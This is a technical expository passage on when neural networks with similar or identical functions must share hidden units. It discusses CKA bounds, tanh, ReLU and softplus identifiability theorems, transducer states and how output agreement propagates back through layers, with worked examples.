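Without any such condition, a high CKA score still implies weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi prove this by constructing the map. Let $c$ be the CKA score, and suppose A's layer is no wider than B's. Rescale A's layer so that its table has the same overall size as B's. The squared difference between the tables is then $2(1-c)\|K_B\|^2$. Since a table determines the layer's centred responses up to a rotation, similar tables mean that some rotation brings the responses close together. Restoring the averages gives an injective affine map from A to B,

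$$E(z) = \tau\, Q^\top (z - \mu_A) + \mu_B,$$

where $\tau$ is the scale and $Q$ the rotation. Its error satisfies

$$\omega \;\le\; (2r)^{1/4}\, \|K_B\|^{1/2}\, (1-c)^{1/4},$$

where $K_B$ is here averaged over inputs and $r$ is at most the number of units in the two layers together.

Because of the fourth root, CKA must be very close to 1 to guarantee a small error. For two layers of 100 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that the map explains 80 per cent of the variance. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5, the figure in the earlier invented example, CKA must be about 0.999998. The error shrinks faster as CKA approaches 1 if the layers' activity has no very weak directions, but the faster rate involves a constant that nobody has calculated for real networks.

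The map is a rotation, so it doesn't identify individual units. Identifying them requires high CKA at two adjacent layers and then the exact or approximate theorem. High CKA also implies a good regression fit, but the converse is false. The duplicated layers had a perfect fit and a CKA close to zero, so a low CKA is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Similar activity and shared algorithms

Interpretability researchers may care less about the units than about whether two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, relate this question to linear similarity. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. The difference $D$ between two interpretations is the farthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. If $d$ is the error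 of the best linear maps between two networks' activity, in both directions, their results amount to

$$\frac{d - s}{L + 1} \;\le\; D \;\le\; d + s + 2w + C_1 + C_2.$$

Here $s$ combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in relating their activity linearly to those outputs. $L$ limits how much a change in the circuit can alter the activity, and $w$ is the error in recovering circuit distances from activity. $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary.

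A large $d$ therefore shows that the interpretations differ, but a small $d$ doesn't show that they are the same. Even if $d$ is zero, the upper bound is at least $C_1 + C_2$, which is large if an interpretation is so general that very different circuits implement it.

Sun and Toneva turn the idea into a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They make variants of each network that should still use the same algorithm, for example by altering components outside the relevant circuit. They then check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

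The researchers hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the six sort the list and two count its elements. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Linear similarity can thus distinguish algorithms in practice, but because it allows any linear map, it provides no evidence that the same units carry out the algorithm.

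### Does the choice of measure matter for demanding tasks?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude from their theorems that if demanding tasks force minimal networks to share units, the loosest and strictest measures of similarity should agree. The search for the right way to compare models with brains would then be "a bit moot".

Existing similarity measures disagree considerably. Yamins and Nayebi report figures from Soni and colleagues (2024), who scored a collection of models with several measures. Ridge regression correlated with RSA at 0.73 and with CKA at 0.67, and RSA correlated with CKA at 0.64. Even at the highest of these correlations, one score accounts for only about half the variance in the other.

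Yamins and Nayebi propose that redundant features in the models, or uneven sampling of neurons in the brain data, could make the scores differ even when the core is the same. The sampling effect can be large. Suppose a brain area has nine patches of neurons whose similarity patterns are orthogonal and equally strong. Recording from one patch alone gives an RSA score of $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, against the whole area. Recording more neurons from the same patch would not help, whereas a uniform sample would approach the correct score as it grew. The explanation is therefore testable, but they leave open which cause is responsible.

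Bo and colleagues (2024) found that RSA and CKA tracked the models' behaviour better than ridge regression did. Yamins and Nayebi predict the reverse for networks that a task strongly constrains, because regression is unaffected by redundant features. They reply that their theory doesn't apply to Bo et al.'s comparison because many of the networks had random filters and performed poorly. That is fair, but the prediction therefore still needs a test on well-trained networks alone.

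Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even if their activity is unrelated. For two unrelated layers with $d$ independent units each and $n$ inputs, their analysis implies an average CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 units and 1,000 images that is 0.5, and with 10,000 images it is 0.09. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. Testing a regression on new images can guard against chance fits, but CKA has no fitted parameters to test this way, so it needs another baseline.

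Gröger and colleagues estimate the similarity expected by chance by shuffling which inputs correspond and recomputing the score many times. They then rescale the real score so that chance level becomes zero. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger vision and language models largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. It remained for a measure based only on whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. For ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, chance agreement on that measure is 1 per cent.

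This contradicts the idea that any similarity measure is adequate, at least for networks trained on different kinds of data. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply to networks that solve the same task, and Yamins and Nayebi expect much less alignment between networks trained on different tasks. The chance baseline affects both cases, so raw CKA scores from wide layers need correcting in both.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local relationships converge. They connected all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, this global measure also rose with model capacity. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of shared links to agree.

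At the most tolerant strictness setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduces a link's contribution by about 9 per cent, while at the middle setting the same difference removes almost all of it. Duplicating or rescaling units can change distances by far more than 10 per cent without changing the function, so weak agreement on distances doesn't show that the networks compute different things. Agreement on neighbours or trees doesn't identify units either, because both depend only on distances, which stay the same when we rotate a layer.

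## When does a network's function determine its hidden units?

The similarity measures all require access to both networks' hidden activity, but inputs and outputs can sometimes be enough to establish that hidden units match. If two networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1, and give the same output for every input, their hidden units must match in every layer once we remove redundant units. If the networks use ReLU instead, some units must match, but others can differ.

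### Why a tanh network has only one minimal form

Since $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, we can reverse the sign of a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing the network's function. We can also reorder the hidden units. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann (1992) showed that these sign flips and reorderings are the only changes to the weights and biases that preserve the function. This result requires every hidden unit to have an output that varies with the input and a nonzero outgoing weight. It also requires that no two units have incoming weights and biases that are the same or exactly opposite.

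Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give a proof that treats the input as a complex number. Take a network with one input and a unit with incoming weight $\omega$ and bias $\theta$. Its output becomes infinite at the points

$$t = \frac{-\theta + i\pi\left(k + \tfrac12\right)}{\omega}, \qquad k = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \ldots$$

These points are called poles. With no bias, a unit with weight 2 has its nearest pole at about $0.79i$, and a unit with weight 1 at about $1.57i$. The unit with weight 1 has no pole at $0.79i$, so it can't cancel or reproduce the steeper unit's pole there. Only a unit with the same steepness and centre can, and it must be a copy or a mirror image of the steeper unit. If two networks compute the same function, their steepest units therefore match. We can subtract those and go on to the next steepest, much as in the softplus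 proof, which used high frequencies instead of poles.

In a deep network the poles also show which layer a unit is in. In $\tanh(\tanh(t))$, the inner value grows without limit near $1.57i$ and passes through every value at which the outer tanh is infinite, so the outer unit's poles accumulate at the inner unit's pole. Fefferman (1994) used this pattern to show that the function of a deep tanh network determines its depth, widths and weights, again up to reordering and sign flips. The proof required every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer, and the biases in each layer to be nonzero and all different. It also ruled out certain ratios between weights. For example, in a layer of ten units, the ratio of two weights from the same lower unit could not be any fraction with a denominator up to 10,000. Almost all fully connected networks satisfy these conditions, but a network with a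 single missing connection does not.

Vlačić and Bölcskei removed the restrictions. They asked whether any network without removable units can output zero for every input. If none can, then two networks compute the same function only because of identities within a single layer, such as $\tanh(t) + \tanh(-t) = 0$. They proved that none can for tanh, so the result holds for tanh networks with missing connections, connections that skip layers, and different widths and depths.

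Removing redundant units from a wider tanh network doesn't change what the remaining units compute, and it ends at the one minimal network for that function. So every tanh network with a given function, however wide, contains a counterpart of every unit in that minimal network, up to sign. Yamins and Nayebi's exact theorem gives a similar result for ReLU and softplus, but it requires agreement at two adjacent hidden layers. The tanh theorem doesn't extend to softplus because it covers only combinations of units that add up to a constant, and mirrored softplus units leave a linear term.

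Tanh is analytic, like softplus, so the two networks' functions need to agree only on a small region of inputs, but they must agree exactly there. A wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate a deep one as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs, yet it has no units that correspond to those in the deep network's later layers. The theorem therefore cannot give a general guarantee for nearly equal functions without limits on the networks' size or shape.

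### Dividing the weight of a duplicated unit

A single spare unit is enough to make the weights ambiguous. The earlier division of an outgoing weight of 3 between two copies, as 1 and 2, is only one of infinitely many. Suppose the unit belongs to the minimal network and has preactivation $z$. For any number $a$, and whatever the nonlinearity $\varphi$,

$$3\varphi(z) = a\,\varphi(z) + (3 - a)\,\varphi(z).$$

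Weights of 10 and $-7$ work just as well. Ranking units by the size of their outgoing weights would make this pair look far more important than the first, though both pairs do exactly the same thing.

At $a = 3$ the second copy has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any values. They can change until the unit is a copy of some other unit, and it can then take over part of that unit's outgoing weight. The possible solutions therefore form continuous families, which join where the spare unit has no effect. In a tanh network, every solution contains at least one unit with preactivation $z$ or $-z$. The function determines the total outgoing weight of these units, with the sign flipped for those with preactivation $-z$, but not how many there are or how they divide the weight.

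### Reading a ReLU network off its corners

A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the corners lie on the units' gates. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into a procedure that recovers a network by querying it. Take a network with two inputs, two first-layer units with preactivations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a second-layer unit with preactivation

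$$z = \rho(x_1) + 2\rho(x_2) - 2.$$

Assume that other second-layer units make all three gates visible in the output. The first-layer gates are the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$. The second-layer unit's gate is a bent line that follows $x_2 = 1$ on the left, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$ in the upper right quadrant and $x_1 = 2$ at the bottom. We know none of this at the start and proceed as follows.

1. Query the network along a random line through the input space. Wherever the slope of the output changes, the line has crossed a gate, and a binary search finds the exact point.
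2. Find more corners close to that point and fit a flat piece through them.
3. Extend the piece and test whether it is still a gate far away. The line $x_1 = 0$ passes, so it belongs to the first layer, and its equation gives that unit's weights and bias up to a common multiple. The line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$ fails beyond the point $(0, 1)$, so it belongs to a deeper unit.
4. Follow the bent gate across each first-layer gate. At $(0, 1)$ its equation changes from $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$ to $2x_2 = 2$. The term that disappears is the first unit's contribution, which gives it a weight of 1 and shows that it is off to the left. At $(2, 0)$ the term $2x_2$ disappears, so the second unit has a weight of 2.
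5. Read the bias of $-2$ off the gate's position, and repeat the process for the next layer.

Rolnick and Körding proved that this method recovers almost every network in which each gate produces a corner in the output and the gates of every two connected units cross. Only the order and positive scaling of the hidden units remain undetermined. In experiments, they recovered the first layers of networks with two to four layers very accurately, including networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, except for a small fraction of the weights in some runs.

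*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which this kind of result holds for two networks with the same layer widths that agree on a chosen set of inputs, rather than on all possible inputs.

### Gates that never show in the output

A tanh unit affects the output for every input, but a ReLU unit passes nothing on when it is off. For example, two networks could each take inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1.

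| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer preactivations | $1-a-b$ and $c$ | $1-b-c$ and $a$ |
| Second-layer preactivation | $\rho(1-a-b) - c$ | $\rho(1-b-c) - a$ |
| Output | 1 minus the second unit's output | 1 minus the second unit's output |

Networks A and B both compute $a + b + c$, capped at 1. For the inputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, both give 0.6. For 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the second-layer preactivation is $-0.3$ in A and $-0.7$ in B, but ReLU turns each into zero, so both networks give 1.

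The second-layer gate recurs, switching at $a + b + c = 1$ in both networks. In the first layer, A has a gate at $a + b = 1$, which B lacks, and B has one at $b + c = 1$. Neither first-layer gate leaves a corner in the output, because the second-layer unit is never on where they switch. The first layers aren't even weakly aligned, because $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ produce the same activations in A's first layer but different ones in B's. So ReLU networks can compute identical functions without having even weakly aligned hidden layers.

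These networks are wasteful, since a single hidden unit could compute the same function. The example comes from a law of many-valued logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1 and "or" means adding and capping at 1. Under this law, the order in which we combine three terms doesn't matter. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) translate suitably non-degenerate ReLU networks, with inputs and output between 0 and 1, into formulas of this logic. They proved that two such networks have the same function exactly when a finite series of rewrites permitted by the logic's laws turns one formula into the other, even if the networks differ in width and depth. The theorem doesn't identify which units survive the rewriting, and the example shows that some do not.

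*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a test for individual first-layer gates in networks with two hidden layers. It applies to generic networks that have the same architecture and compute the same function on all inputs. A first-layer gate in one network must recur in the other if, at some point on the gate, at least one second-layer unit is on. A's gate at $a + b = 1$ fails this test on the inputs we allowed. The test is more useful than a theorem about the whole network for deciding whether a particular unit must recur, because the guarantee still holds for the visible gates when a few others are hidden.

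Units that are always on have a freedom of their own. A layer above the first receives only nonnegative numbers, so a unit there with nonnegative weights and bias never switches off. It can make up for a mirrored gate:

$$\rho(h_1 - h_2) + 2(h_1 + h_2) = \rho(h_2 - h_1) + (3h_1 + h_2) \qquad \text{for } h_1, h_2 \ge 0.$$

The first units on the two sides have the same gate, but with on and off exchanged. The second units, $h_1 + h_2$ and $3h_1 + h_2$, are always on and do not match. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that compensation of this kind is part of the general description of such layers. They also constructed networks in which the function of every two consecutive layers determines their weights, but the function of the whole network does not. Checking two consecutive layers at a time can therefore miss other weights that give the whole network the same function.

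### How often does the function leave ReLU weights free?

Gegenfurtner and colleagues credit Petzka and colleagues (2020) with showing that the function of a generic ReLU network with one hidden layer determines the network, up to reordering and positive scaling of its hidden units. The exceptions include networks in which a group of units adds up to a linear function, like the three mirrored units in the earlier identity.

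For deeper networks, researchers first proved that there is a region of weight settings that the function determines, up to the usual reordering and scaling. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved this for architectures whose layers never get wider, comparing only generic networks. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covers architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. The "most" in that title refers to architectures, and the region may be a small part of all the possible settings.

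Grigsby and colleagues estimated how small by generating 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and counting the independent ways in which slight changes to the weights could alter the function. If the count falls short of the maximum, some weights can change without affecting the function, in ways other than the usual rescaling. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum.

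| Inputs and units per hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

When they kept 5 inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. All these networks were small and untrained, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to trained models.

They also exaggerate the problem for anyone interested in units, because a free weight need not mean a free gate. Take a second-layer unit with preactivation

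$$z = \rho(-x) - w\,\rho(x) - 1.$$

The second-layer unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1)$ is off for all positive $x$ whenever $w$ is zero or more, so $w = 1$ and $w = 5$ produce the same output. The preactivation at $x = 2$ is $-3$ for $w = 1$ and $-11$ for $w = 5$, but the gate is at $x = -1$ for both. Grigsby and colleagues list this case, two connected units that are never on together, among four ways, besides reordering and rescaling units, that weights can change without changing a network's function. In another, the activity feeding a unit stays within a lower-dimensional flat region wherever the unit is on. The unit's weights can then change in directions along which that activity never varies, without affecting the unit's output. In the other two cases, a unit is always off or a later layer erases what an earlier one did, and gates can also move without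 changing the function.

Removing spare units doesn't always make a network's weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar constructed ReLU networks that no narrower network of the same depth can replace, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. This happens across a whole region of weight settings, so it isn't a rare accident. Tanh networks without redundant units, by contrast, are always unique. The ReLU result also means that Yamins and Nayebi need more than the absence of removable units to argue that agreement at the output spreads backwards through the layers.

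No one has yet completely described how the parameters and layer widths of ordinary deep ReLU networks can vary without changing their function. *Flat oceans* (November 2026) listed complete descriptions for tanh-type networks, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and generic three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck.

### Systems that carry a state

An agent or a recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so here the question is whether its behaviour determines its internal state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that observe only part of their surroundings and bet on what will happen after a series of actions. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way both times, so on average it wins half its bets, while the best possible rate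 is 0.8. Its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best rate, is 0.375. An agent with very low regret therefore can't confuse the two histories very often.

Nayebi proved that two agents' memories are functions of each other, and so are the same up to an invertible relabelling, when three conditions hold: both agents' regret on the same bets tends to zero, the bets test every difference between histories that calls for a confident change of bet, and neither memory records any other difference.

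The relabelling can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose A stores two bits, $p$ and $q$, in two units. B stores $p$ in its first unit, and its second unit is 1 when exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is 1. Each memory determines the other, but B's second unit is not a unit of A, nor even an affine function of A's units. The theorem therefore does not establish weak alignment, and Yamins and Nayebi present their own results as a way to determine the form of the map. The minimality condition is also demanding, since a trained agent may well remember things that none of its bets require.

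Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gets closer to weak alignment by restricting how the state can change. A transducer is a system with a hidden state that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. In a linear transducer the state is a vector $\xi$, each combination of action and output multiplies it by a matrix $M$, and a readout $\lambda$ turns the result into a probability. Two such systems with the same behaviour and the smallest possible dimension differ only by an invertible matrix $L$:

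$$\lambda M \xi = (\lambda L^{-1})(L M L^{-1})(L \xi).$$

This agreement is exact, but only up to a linear map, because the system, like a purely linear network, has no preferred set of coordinates.

Unlike the tanh theorem, this one still gives approximate weak alignment when the two systems' behaviour differs slightly. Suppose that, for every series of actions, the two systems' output distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a linear map carries the second system's minimal state onto the first's with an error of at most $2\Gamma\varepsilon$, where $\Gamma$ can be calculated from the first system's behaviour alone.

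Cifuentes shows that, by contrast, some behaviours have no common minimal form, even approximately, when the transducer has ordinary states and transition probabilities. A third kind, the predictive transducer, allows a state to contain only information about the future that the visible history also provides. It has a unique minimal form, with one state for each set of histories that lead to the same predictions. But two systems that almost always behave alike can have completely different futures after a rare history, and their minimal forms then differ substantially. Cifuentes avoids this by requiring the two systems' predictions to be close after every possible history, however unlikely.

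Even the exact version for predictive transducers identifies states rather than units. One of Cifuentes's examples alternates between the outputs 0 and 1 and needs two states. A network could store them in one unit that is on or off, or as two patterns across a hundred units, and the theorem does not determine which.

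## How does agreement at the output travel back through the layers?

The theorem about adjacent layers assumes that two networks already agree at their hidden layers, which is much of what needs explaining. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a theorem that starts from weak alignment at a single layer, which can be the output. If both networks have minimal layers and meet some further conditions, their units match one to one in every earlier layer. They call this backward spread *zippering*, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues measured in AlexNet-like networks. Several key ideas for the proof, including the definition of a minimal softplus layer, came from OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro, and Yamins and Nayebi checked the final proofs themselves.

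### One step back

Let $s$ be the last compared layer, and suppose that an injective affine map $E_s$ carries A's preactivations there exactly onto B's for every input in the task's set $\Omega$. If we write both sides in terms of the layer below, the agreement becomes

$$b + \sum_j v_j\,\varphi(g_j(x)) = \tilde b + \sum_i \tilde v_i\,\varphi(\tilde g_i(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in \Omega.$$

Here $g_j$ is the preactivation of A's unit $j$ in layer $s-1$, as a function of the network's input $x$, and $v_j$ denotes the unit's outgoing weights after $E_s$ maps them to B's layer. Symbols with tildes belong to B.

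The two-route equation for adjacent layers looked much the same, but there we assumed that B's preactivations were affine functions of A's. Here we know nothing about how $\tilde g_i$ relates to $g_j$. Both are computed through all the layers below, so each may bend many times.

Suppose the equation can hold only if the two sums contain the same terms in a different order. Every unit of A in layer $s-1$ then has its own counterpart in B, whose preactivation is the same for softplus or a positive multiple for ReLU. Reordering and rescaling make an injective affine map, so the networks agree exactly at layer $s-1$. We can repeat the argument from there, going back one layer each time without measuring hidden activity.

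A null pair would stop the process. Vlačić and Bölcskei give a simple example for the clipped ReLU $\rho_c$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

$$\rho_c(t) = \tfrac12\,\rho_c(2t) + \tfrac12\,\rho_c(2t - 1).$$

One unit does the same job as two others, but neither of them has the same preactivation as that unit. For ReLU and softplus, Yamins and Nayebi have to show that null pairs are impossible or rare. They require both layers to be *minimal* at every step, so that each unit leaves a trace in the next layer that is unique within its network. They also require the pair to be *regular*, so that this trace determines the whole unit.

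### Collecting the pieces of a ReLU gate

The earlier second-layer unit $z = \rho(x_1) + 2\rho(x_2) - 2$ has a bent gate. In the upper right quadrant $z = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, and crossing the gate there changes the slopes of the next layer by the unit's outgoing weights times $(1, 2)$. If no other unit of A has a kink there, B must have a unit with the same piece of gate, because otherwise A's side of the equation would have a kink where B's side was smooth.

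In a minimal ReLU layer, every counted unit has at least one such piece. The task's inputs must cross the piece, it must lie inside a region where all the lower layers are affine, and no other unit in the layer may share it. Each unit also needs a nonzero outgoing weight, and no unit may be a positive or negative multiple of another. Sign-noncancellation, which rules out mirrored partners, now applies to ReLU as well as softplus.

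These conditions rule out one obvious way to build a null pair, which is to put a do-nothing layer at different depths in the two networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer preactivations | $x$ and $-x$ | $x - 1$ |
| Second-layer preactivation | $\rho(x) - \rho(-x) - 1 = x - 1$ | $\rho(x - 1)$ |
| Output | $\rho(x - 1)$ | $\rho(x - 1)$ |

Neither network is minimal, because A's first layer and B's second layer do nothing. A's first-layer units are multiples of each other, and B's second-layer unit is never negative, so no input switches its gate.

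The gate at 1 does recur in B, but one layer earlier. Yamins and Nayebi prove a separate theorem for networks of different depths. If a block of layers in A and a longer block in B agree at both ends, each counted unit in a layer of A has a partner somewhere in a corresponding range of B's layers. Two units from the same layer of A may have partners at different depths in B. The theorem requires similar minimality and regularity conditions, and a range wide enough to contain the partners.

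Even in a minimal layer, matching one piece of a bent gate shows only that B's unit is a multiple of $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ in one quadrant. For adjacent layers, the gates were flat in A's coordinates, so a small piece determined the rest. Here the gate bends into two further pieces, and each must be matched separately.

For ReLU, Yamins and Nayebi therefore make two more assumptions. The first, *coherence*, is that all the pieces of one unit's gate match a single unit in the other network. The second is that the pieces together determine the unit's preactivation everywhere, including where the unit is off. Simple networks can violate either assumption.

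Coherence fails in this equation:

$$\rho\big(2\rho(x) + \rho(-x) - 1\big) = \rho(2x - 1) + \rho(-x - 1).$$

At $x = 3$ both sides are 5, and at $x = -3$ both are 2. The single unit on the left switches at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -1$, while the right side has a separate unit for each switch. Both sides meet the minimality conditions. If the inputs lie between $-3$ and 3, network B can compute the right side using a first-layer unit $x + 3$ that is always on. Network A's first layer has a gate at $x = 0$ that feeds the next layer, but B has no gate at $x = 0$ in any layer.

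The other assumption fails when two units differ only where both are off. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$\rho\big(x - \lambda\,\rho(-x - 1)\big) = \rho(x).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the preactivations at $x = -3$ are $-5$ on the left and $-3$ on the right, and ReLU maps both to zero. Both units have their gate at $x = 0$. But the left side also depends on a unit in the layer below whose gate is at $x = -1$, and the other network need not have a matching unit.

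Yamins and Nayebi describe coherence as "clobberingly strong" and suspect that they do not yet fully understand how best to handle ReLU. But they show that split matches are rare if a unit's gate has enough pieces. Each piece adds a constraint, and eventually the competing units have no weights left to adjust. In the example above, each unit on the right has only one switch to reproduce, which a straight line can always do. The example also works with any positive slopes in place of 2 and 1 and any positive offset in place of 1, so it does not depend on a numerical coincidence.

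### Circling a softplus pole

Softplus has no kinks, so the proof extends the inputs to complex numbers, much as the proofs for tanh do. Since $\sigma(g) = \log(1 + e^g)$, a softplus unit has poles wherever $e^g = -1$. For a unit with preactivation $t$, the nearest are at $t = \pm i\pi$.

The proof uses the fact that $\log Q$ changes by $2\pi i$ when a complex number $Q$ travels once around zero and returns to its starting point.

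1. Choose a pole of A's unit $j$ that no other unit in the layer shares. A minimal softplus layer has one for every unit.
2. Move the input in a small circle around it and follow both sides of the equation.
3. On A's side, every other term comes back to its starting value, while unit $j$'s term changes by $2\pi i\,v_j$.
4. B's side must change by the same amount, so B has a unit with a pole in the same place. Because B's layer is minimal too, there is only one such unit, and its outgoing weights must equal $v_j$.

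Two units can share a pole without being the same, however. Preactivations of $t$ and $3t$ both have a pole at $t = i\pi$, because $e^{i\pi}$ and $e^{3i\pi}$ are both $-1$. With $Z = e^t$, the reason is visible in the algebra:

$$1 + Z^3 = (1 + Z)(1 - Z + Z^2).$$

The expression for the steeper unit contains the other unit's expression as a factor. Regularity excludes the exact whole-number relations between weights that allow such factors, and it also excludes poles that coincide only because the lower layers have removed the difference between two units. B's unit must therefore have the preactivation $g_j$ or $-g_j$, and sign-noncancellation rules out $-g_j$.

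A single pole can thus determine a softplus unit on every input, so the softplus proof doesn't need the ReLU proof's assumption that all of a unit's traces match the same partner.

Minimality without regularity is not enough, as another identity shows:

$$\sigma\big(-\sigma(x)\big) + \sigma\big(-\sigma(\log 2 - x)\big) = \log 2.$$

At $x = 0$ the two terms are 0.405 and 0.288, and at $x = 2$ they are 0.113 and 0.581. Both pairs sum to 0.693, or $\log 2$. We can therefore replace a second-layer unit with preactivation $-\sigma(x)$ with one whose preactivation is $-\sigma(\log 2 - x)$, if we also flip the sign of the outgoing weight and adjust the next bias. At $x = 2$ their preactivations are $-2.13$ and $-0.24$, so neither unit is a copy or mirror image of the other.

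Yamins and Nayebi use a more general form of this identity to build two networks of the same size, with the same output but different hidden units. Each has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output, with 15 weights and biases in all. The construction needs one weight of exactly $-1$ and two of exactly 0, so these networks form a 12-dimensional family in a 15-dimensional space. A network with randomly chosen weights and biases has zero probability of belonging to this family. GPT-5.5 Pro took several hours to find an example of this kind, which is why they aimed for a theorem about almost all networks rather than all.

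### How rare are the exceptions?

The argument for "almost all" is based on counting dimensions. Suppose the layer and everything below it have 15 adjustable numbers in total. Yamins and Nayebi assume *Jacobian regularity*, which means that any small change to these numbers, other than reordering or rescaling units, changes the layer's function to first order. A given network's partner in a null pair then can't vary continuously, so the set of all null pairs has at most 15 dimensions. If it had exactly 15, every network in some region would have a partner.

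To rule that out, they assume that any family of null pairs this large contains a pair that meets the minimality and regularity conditions. The kink or pole argument then shows that the two layers in that pair have the same units, so it cannot be a null pair. The set therefore has at most 14 dimensions, and the networks that have a partner take up zero volume in the space.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that one good pair exists. The assumption is plausible for softplus because the unit is never completely off. The functions that test for failure are also analytic, so if such a test succeeds at one point of a connected family, it can fail only on a set of measure zero. Yamins and Nayebi explain how one would check the conditions for a given architecture.

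For ReLU, Jacobian regularity can fail across whole regions of weight space. In the example with $\lambda$, every positive value gives the same output, and slight changes to the other weights don't make the extra gate detectable from the output, so regularity fails for every network in that region. Grigsby and colleagues found free weights in many small random networks, which suggests that such regions are large. "Generically" in the ReLU theorem is best read as "for almost all networks in those regions where the conditions hold somewhere".

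### The cost of depth

With approximate agreement, an error at one layer can grow at each step back. Let $e_s$ be the root-mean-square error of the comparison map at the last layer, summed over units as before, and let $L_r$ be the largest factor by which an error at layer $r+1$ can grow on its way to layer $r$. The factor is large when some change to the units of layer $r$ barely affects the next layer. If we scale each ReLU unit's preactivation to a root-mean-square size of 1, a unit that misses the threshold $\theta$ contributes more than $(1-\theta)^2$ to the squared error. Dividing the largest possible squared error by this amount limits the number of misses, so

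$$\text{share of units matched at } \theta \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e_s^2\,L_{s-1}^2 \cdots L_r^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}.$$

Softplus units have a fixed scale, so their version also divides by $c^2$, where $c$ is a lower limit on how much each unit varies. The used-unit budget $m$ does not appear, because every counted unit in a minimal layer must match. Spare units must be removed before the comparison, and $d_r$ counts only those that remain.

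Depth has a severe effect. Suppose the final error is 0.01, the threshold is 0.9, each layer has 100 counted units, and the error can triple at each step.

| Layers back | Largest possible error | Share guaranteed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.43 | nothing |
| 6 | 7.29 | nothing |

To guarantee 93 per cent after six layers, the final error would have to be below 0.0004. Even 0.01 is strict, because if the final layer has 100 outputs, each with a variance of 1, the comparison map must explain all but a millionth of the variance. But if the factor were 1 instead of 3, the guarantee would be the same at every depth. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for any architecture.

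The bound also holds only if the error stays below a threshold at every step, and that threshold can be tiny. For example, changing the weight in the softplus unit with preactivation $-\sigma(x)$ from $-1$ to $-0.99$ breaks the exact identity, so the network is no longer in the exceptional family. But with an outgoing weight of 1, the output changes by less than 0.003 at every $x$, so the two networks still nearly agree while their second-layer units differ as much as before. Although the exceptional family has measure zero, networks close to it therefore matter for approximate agreement, and a final error of 0.003 is too large to distinguish a true match from this false one.

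Yamins and Nayebi require a minimum margin $c$ for outgoing weights and differences between units, which keeps their approximate theorems away from such places. Private traces need this margin here too. With fixed margins, they can also prove that if the final error shrinks to zero along a sequence of pairs, every counted unit eventually matches at any threshold below 1.

### Does training avoid the exceptions?

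A set of measure zero is negligible if we draw weights from a smooth distribution, but training doesn't draw weights that way and could lead to the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi raise this objection, say they see no immediate reason to expect training to do this, and leave the question to future work.

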